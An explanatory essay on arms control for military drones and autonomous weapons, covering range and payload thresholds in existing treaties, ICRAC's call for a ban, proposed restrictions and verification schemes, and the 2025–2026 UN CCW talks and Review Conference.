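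Alwardt instead proposed regulating how and where armed forces use such weapons, for example by restricting them in cities. That avoids having to tell civilian and military drones apart, but he acknowledged that nobody has a proven way to verify such rules either.

### One drone under the existing rules

Several existing or former agreements contain range or payload thresholds, but they would classify the same aircraft differently. One example is Ukraine's Liutyi, which has a range of at least 1,500 km and a payload of at most 70 kg.

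| Rule | What it covers | The Liutyi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTCR Category I | At least 500 kg carried at least 300 km | Not covered, because the payload is too small |
| MTCR Category II | At least 300 km with any payload | Covered |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms, missile category | Remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles and a range of at least 25 km | Probably covered |
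| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Covered only if it counts as a cruise missile |
| CFE Treaty | Aircraft armed to engage targets, of any mass | Disputable, because the drone is itself the weapon |
| Altmann's mass classes | Divided at 100 and 1,000 kg empty mass | Probably the middle class |

The last entry is an estimate based on payload and range, because the crews gave no empty mass. But it is the only classification here that an inspector could settle by weighing the drone.

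The rules also have different legal effects. The UN only asks states to report their arms transfers to its Register, and optionally their holdings. The MTCR restricts exports, and its 500 kg threshold reflects its original purpose, to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Altmann thought export controls were useful for delay but could not replace a treaty, because they let producers arm themselves and their allies without limit.

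The INF Treaty of 1987 was the only one of these agreements to prohibit weapons because of their range. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles within its range limits. Russia later argued that the ban also covered long-range American drones, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. The United States replied that drones were not missiles, although it had grouped the two together under the MTCR. So a precise range limit did not prevent a dispute about which vehicles it applied to.

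### Smaller aircraft and missiles

Altmann studied the smallest weapons again with Mathias Pilch in the TU Dortmund project. They defined a small aircraft as one below 2 m in size and a very small one as below 0.2 m. For missiles, the corresponding limits were diameters of 69 mm and 40 mm. Their survey found 129 types of aircraft from 27 countries, including relevant unarmed models but no hobby aircraft, and 50 types of missile from 17 countries. They concluded that engineers could eventually build armed drones a few centimetres across and missiles 10 or 20 mm thick, with correspondingly tiny warheads.

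They most wanted states to prohibit autonomous attack and swarms of autonomous armed systems, whatever their size. If states refused, they recommended limiting the size and quality of swarms and setting a minimum size for armed drones and missiles. At the least, they wanted states to cap their holdings of small and very small ones. The minimum size would apply only to armed vehicles, whereas in 2013 Altmann had wanted to ban small unarmed ones as well. The narrower limit is more realistic now that small civilian drones are widespread, but it brings back the problem of someone arming a civilian drone later.

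### The treaties today

Altmann called in 2013 for states to revive the CFE Treaty. Russia withdrew from it on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending it. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) says that suspension is not termination and that the parties could in principle apply the treaty again if Russia changed its conduct. Germany still intends to observe its own ceilings.

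The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violations and withdrew. New START, which expired in February 2026, would not have stopped either country from building an uncrewed nuclear bomber, because it only required them to notify each other of new types and exhibit them. Altmann wanted its successor to ban such bombers, but there is no successor. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Russia had offered to keep the old limits, while the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik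 reported, but such a statement does not limit any weapons.

The MTCR's strictest rule is that members should refuse almost all exports of Category I systems, but the United States has largely stopped applying it to drones. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, whatever their range and payload. In September 2025 the United States began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). This opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

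Supporters of the change have a reasonable technical argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017) pointed out that when governments set up the MTCR in 1987, most drones were one-way targets for testing missiles or very short-range surveillance craft. A reusable Reaper resembles a fighter more than a cruise missile. The CFE negotiators also grouped armed drones with fighters, but they did so to cap the numbers of both. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* takes nearly the opposite view from Altmann's and calls the targeted spread of American missiles and drones "part of the solution".

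In the April 2022 draft that followed talks in Istanbul, Russia wanted to limit the range of Ukraine's missiles to 40 km, while Ukraine proposed 280 km. They never agreed on a figure. The limit would have applied only to Ukraine, so it was closer to disarming one side than to the mutual restraint ICRAC had in mind.

### If the great powers refuse

In 2013 Altmann suggested that the United States and Britain might eventually see a ban as in their own long-term interest, but perhaps only after a catastrophic attack. He was somewhat encouraged by the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, for which campaigners overcame military objections by drawing attention to civilian victims.

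That precedent doesn't fit his ceilings very well. Mützenich and Bieger noted that the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions convention. States that join such a convention can still stop their own forces from using an inhumane weapon. But a ceiling meant to protect two rivals from surprise attack does little unless both accept it, and the states with the most drones are the most likely to refuse.

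In 2026 Altmann called the geopolitical situation "extremely unfavorable" for preventive arms control. He argued that researchers should still work out limits now, to be ready if relations improve and to help improve them. Some governments are making similar preparations. Germany is keeping its trained inspectors, and Graef reports that several NATO members planned to continue inspecting each other's forces outside the CFE Treaty so that their inspectors stay in practice.

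## Why did ICRAC want autonomous weapons banned, and how far has the call got?

Governments have largely ignored the proposed limits on remotely controlled drones, but they have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. ICRAC's members wanted these weapons banned for several reasons, only some of which depend on how well the machines perform.

The legal argument rests on the law of war, which obliges an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Altmann said in 2010 that these judgements require assessing a complex situation, that the law takes human reasoning as its standard, and that artificial intelligence would probably not reach that standard for the foreseeable future. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh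 21, describes how a machine could fail. Engineers train a system to recognise soldiers with rifles, but it learns to look for people holding long, thin objects, so it may attack someone with an umbrella or a crutch.

The founders argued on moral grounds that machines should not decide to kill people. Anyone who accepts this would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. Critics can reply that if such a machine killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, following the principle would lead to more civilian deaths.

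The Berlin signatories also feared that autonomous weapons would obscure who is responsible for a war crime. If a drone chooses its own target and hits an ambulance, the commander can say he never picked it, and the programmers can say they couldn't have foreseen the situation. States could hold whoever launches the drone responsible, but a court may be reluctant to convict a commander for something he could not have predicted.

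Autonomous weapons could also start a war by accident, a danger Altmann thought would be greatest if both sides' fleets were autonomous. Better target recognition would not remove this danger, because a lawful attack on a warship can still start a war. Faster machines would make it worse, since people would have less time to step in.

### Four decisions for humans

The Berlin signatories reserved four decisions for humans. Two concern harm to people, and the others are whether to start combat between military units and whether to start a war, including, in ICRAC's text, a war against a non-state group. The rule on combat goes beyond protecting individuals, since it would forbid a robot boat from deciding to fire on another robot boat even with nobody on board either.

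The signatories allowed exceptions for long-customary automation and for situations where there is a compelling case that automation is necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat. Altmann's 2013 test was more precise. He would have exempted weapons from before his cut-off year of 2000 only if they recognise targets in a simple way and a human could not react in time. Such weapons are mainly torpedoes, air defences and the guns and missiles that protect ships at close range.

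Singapore's delegate described such a case in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The Berlin exceptions would probably cover this case, but the signatories rejected the argument that robots must be free to use violence to defend themselves. So a machine could shoot down a missile heading for a town, but a drone could not autonomously shoot its way past an enemy drone. A battery that protects both a town and its own launchers would be harder to classify.

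### Limits instead of a ban

Armin Krishnan of the University of Texas at El Paso argued in 2009 that a ban would not work. He thought states were unlikely to agree to one, and that inspectors would need access to a robot's control software and memory, which he considered too intrusive. He proposed restrictions instead:

- the weapon may attack only inside a zone, defined by coordinates, that reconnaissance has shown to contain only military targets;
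- armed forces may not use it among civilians;
- its firepower and range are limited;
- a safety switch disables it after some time, or if it permanently loses contact;
- its software may not evolve or learn by itself.

(Krishnan nevertheless signed the Berlin Statement, with its call for a ban, the following year.)

Altmann agreed that such restrictions would be better than nothing if states could not prevent autonomous weapons. He doubted that armed forces would accept the rules on zones and civilians, because those rules remove much of the military advantage. Refugees may walk towards a legitimate target after the reconnaissance is over, so someone might have to watch the zone on live video, in which case a human might as well decide whether to attack. He also thought a ban on self-learning software would be hard to define, and even harder to verify than the ban Krishnan had rejected as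 too intrusive. He did not specifically object to the safety switch or the limits on firepower and range.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin was more hopeful. He aimed to develop robots that obey the law of war and behave more ethically than human soldiers. The idea is plausible in principle, since a robot doesn't have to fire first to save its own life or take revenge. One of his designs would review the robot's conduct after each action, but could only make its rules stricter. Krishnan's ban on self-learning software might well have outlawed that design. Arkin wrote in 2009 that it was too early to say whether the project would succeed, and that "daunting problems" remained.

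### Altmann's forecast

In 2010 Altmann expected that machines would not match a capable human commander for at least one or two decades. He based this on fifty years of slow progress and on the scepticism of roboticists he found credible. He also cited the organisers of RoboCup, who hoped that humanoid robots would beat the football world champions by the middle of the century.

General-purpose AI has since advanced much faster than those fifty years suggested, so slow progress is no longer a good reason to expect machines to fail Altmann's test. A weapon may still fail it, because the software on a cheap drone has to work with poor images and little computing power while an enemy tries to deceive it. A system that reasons well in a data centre may do much worse under those conditions.

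Altmann was also right to fear that military and political motives would bring in autonomous attacks before machines met the legal standard. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Altmann predicted that such early use would markedly increase civilian casualties. That is difficult to check, because the same armies use similar drones under remote control, and outsiders often can't tell which kind carried out an attack.

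Altmann also conceded that if robots consistently performed better than humans, one could argue that the law and ethics of war would even demand replacing the humans. He and Arkin would then agree on the legal argument, though the danger of accidental war would remain. Altmann added that machines at or above the human level could bring existential dangers far beyond war, and that humanity might reasonably decide to prohibit their development. He thought such a prohibition might require a democratically controlled authority above states, with a monopoly on legitimate force.

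The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors respect for the law of war, takes a position between ICRAC's and Krishnan's. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The people at risk include wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The paper therefore proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This limit would rule out attacking a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

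### Checking who made the decision

A software switch can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector who measured and weighed the drone would find no difference. Altmann thought observers might see signs of autonomy by watching tests and training, but he accepted that it would be hard to prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode.

Altmann's answer was to check attacks afterwards. The law of war already contains many rules, such as the one against using incendiary weapons on civilians, that investigators can apply only after the event. Peter Asaro presented a way to do this for drones at the Berlin workshop, and Altmann adopted it. States would have to record all sensor, communication and control data around every attack and make the records available to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Without needing the control software, its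 investigators could look for an operator's command before the weapon's release and compare it with the video the operator was watching. Altmann thought states might accept this because the ICRC is strictly neutral and already visits prisoner-of-war camps, though he admitted many details were still open.

The scheme would work best for large reusable drones with a good radio link. A one-way drone destroys its memory when it hits the target, so the only record is what it sent back. If the enemy jams the link, the drone sends nothing, and jamming is a major reason for letting a drone finish an attack by itself. The state under suspicion would also hold the records, and could lose or forge them. An operator who approves every target within a second, without really looking, would still leave a record that appears to be in order.

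A June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable. A delegate from the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel objected that such terms were unclear, and the final report does not contain the word.

### From campaign to draft text

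Human Rights Watch took up the demand for a ban in 2012, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and the first CCW meeting on the subject was held in 2014. States set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that by 2023 the group had concluded that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations.

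Later that year the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. At the September 2025 session, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 voting members. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) is the source for the mandate and the 42-country declaration.

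The draft was always narrower than the ban ICRAC wanted. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with the law of war, which already forbids their use. States could keep all other autonomous weapons if they ensured "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the measures listed for ensuring it closely resemble Krishnan's.

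| Krishnan, 2009 | Draft of December 2025 | What happened to it by September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only inside a checked zone | Limit the area and keep to "a defined perimeter" | Limit on area still under discussion in the last week, with no figure |
| No use among civilians | Use only against military objects | Gone before the last session |
| Limited firepower and range | Limit target types, duration and number of engagements, but not range | Limit on engagements dropped |
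| Safety switch | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Deactivation still under discussion in the last week |
| No self-learning software | No significant change to the mission without a human, including through real-time machine learning | Dropped |

The draft therefore dealt with the duration, area and scale of an attack. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep these restrictions. But the draft gave no numbers. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that it set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh's delegate complained that phrases like "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional.

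These limits also differ from a cap on a vehicle's range. Under the draft, a commander could send out a drone with a range of 3,000 km if it searched for targets only in, say, a 5 km square for half an hour. A range cap would forbid that drone, but would allow one that can fly 100 km from its base and choose targets anywhere within that distance, an area of about 31,000 square kilometres, or roughly the size of Belgium. An area limit therefore does more to protect civilians near the target. A country that fears a surprise attack gains more from a range cap, because its rival can change the permitted search area in minutes. The draft's limits would also not apply to remotely controlled drones.

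### The last week of the expert group

The group adopted its report by consensus at the start of September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. On the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off, each of the two countries had about ten lawyers changing the text so quickly that smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The passages they removed included a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike, which was close to ICRAC's central demand.

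Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other losses, including the references to ethics and to predictable and reliable systems. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it affirms the need for human control and judgement. Austria's delegate also wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text, though he said the result was well below expectations and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

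The report does contain an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon: weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the human operating them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this description is very broad because it depends on what a system can do. Read literally, it seems to include a drone with an autonomous mode even while a human is flying it. That would help with the problem of the software switch only if someone could find out that the mode exists.

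Governments disagreed most about what human control requires. Altmann wanted a person to decide each release of a weapon. Israel's delegate objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because it might suggest that someone must control the system throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment earlier, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and activate it. The group settled on "control and human judgment", although supporters of the older phrase feared that the new word order would allow control without a human. ICRAC's rule has lost support even among those who want a treaty, since the ICRC's delegate told the meeting that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects in each attack.

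Russia's delegate went further at a preparatory meeting that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm done in war, a hope that Arkin expresses more cautiously.

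The United States likewise argues that existing law is enough, and its policy may be changing. According to Tan, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 directive contains several safeguards similar to those the diplomats cut from the UN text. The government had not published a new version by late September.

### The Review Conference

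The CCW's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count at the halfway point). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. China's delegate had earlier asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

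The conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, was then weakened. It had a clear majority early in the week, but by Friday night its supporters had retreated from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and they were gone by half past three.

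States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and gave themselves two years to do it. They did not decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems about right, because states now have a deadline and a task that goes beyond discussion, which they lacked in 2014, but any one of the 128 members can still block the result.

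Some observers and former military officials think states that want a treaty should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as campaigners did for landmines and cluster munitions. Those states could then agree on binding rules without the consent of Russia or the United States, but the rules would not bind either country unless it joined.
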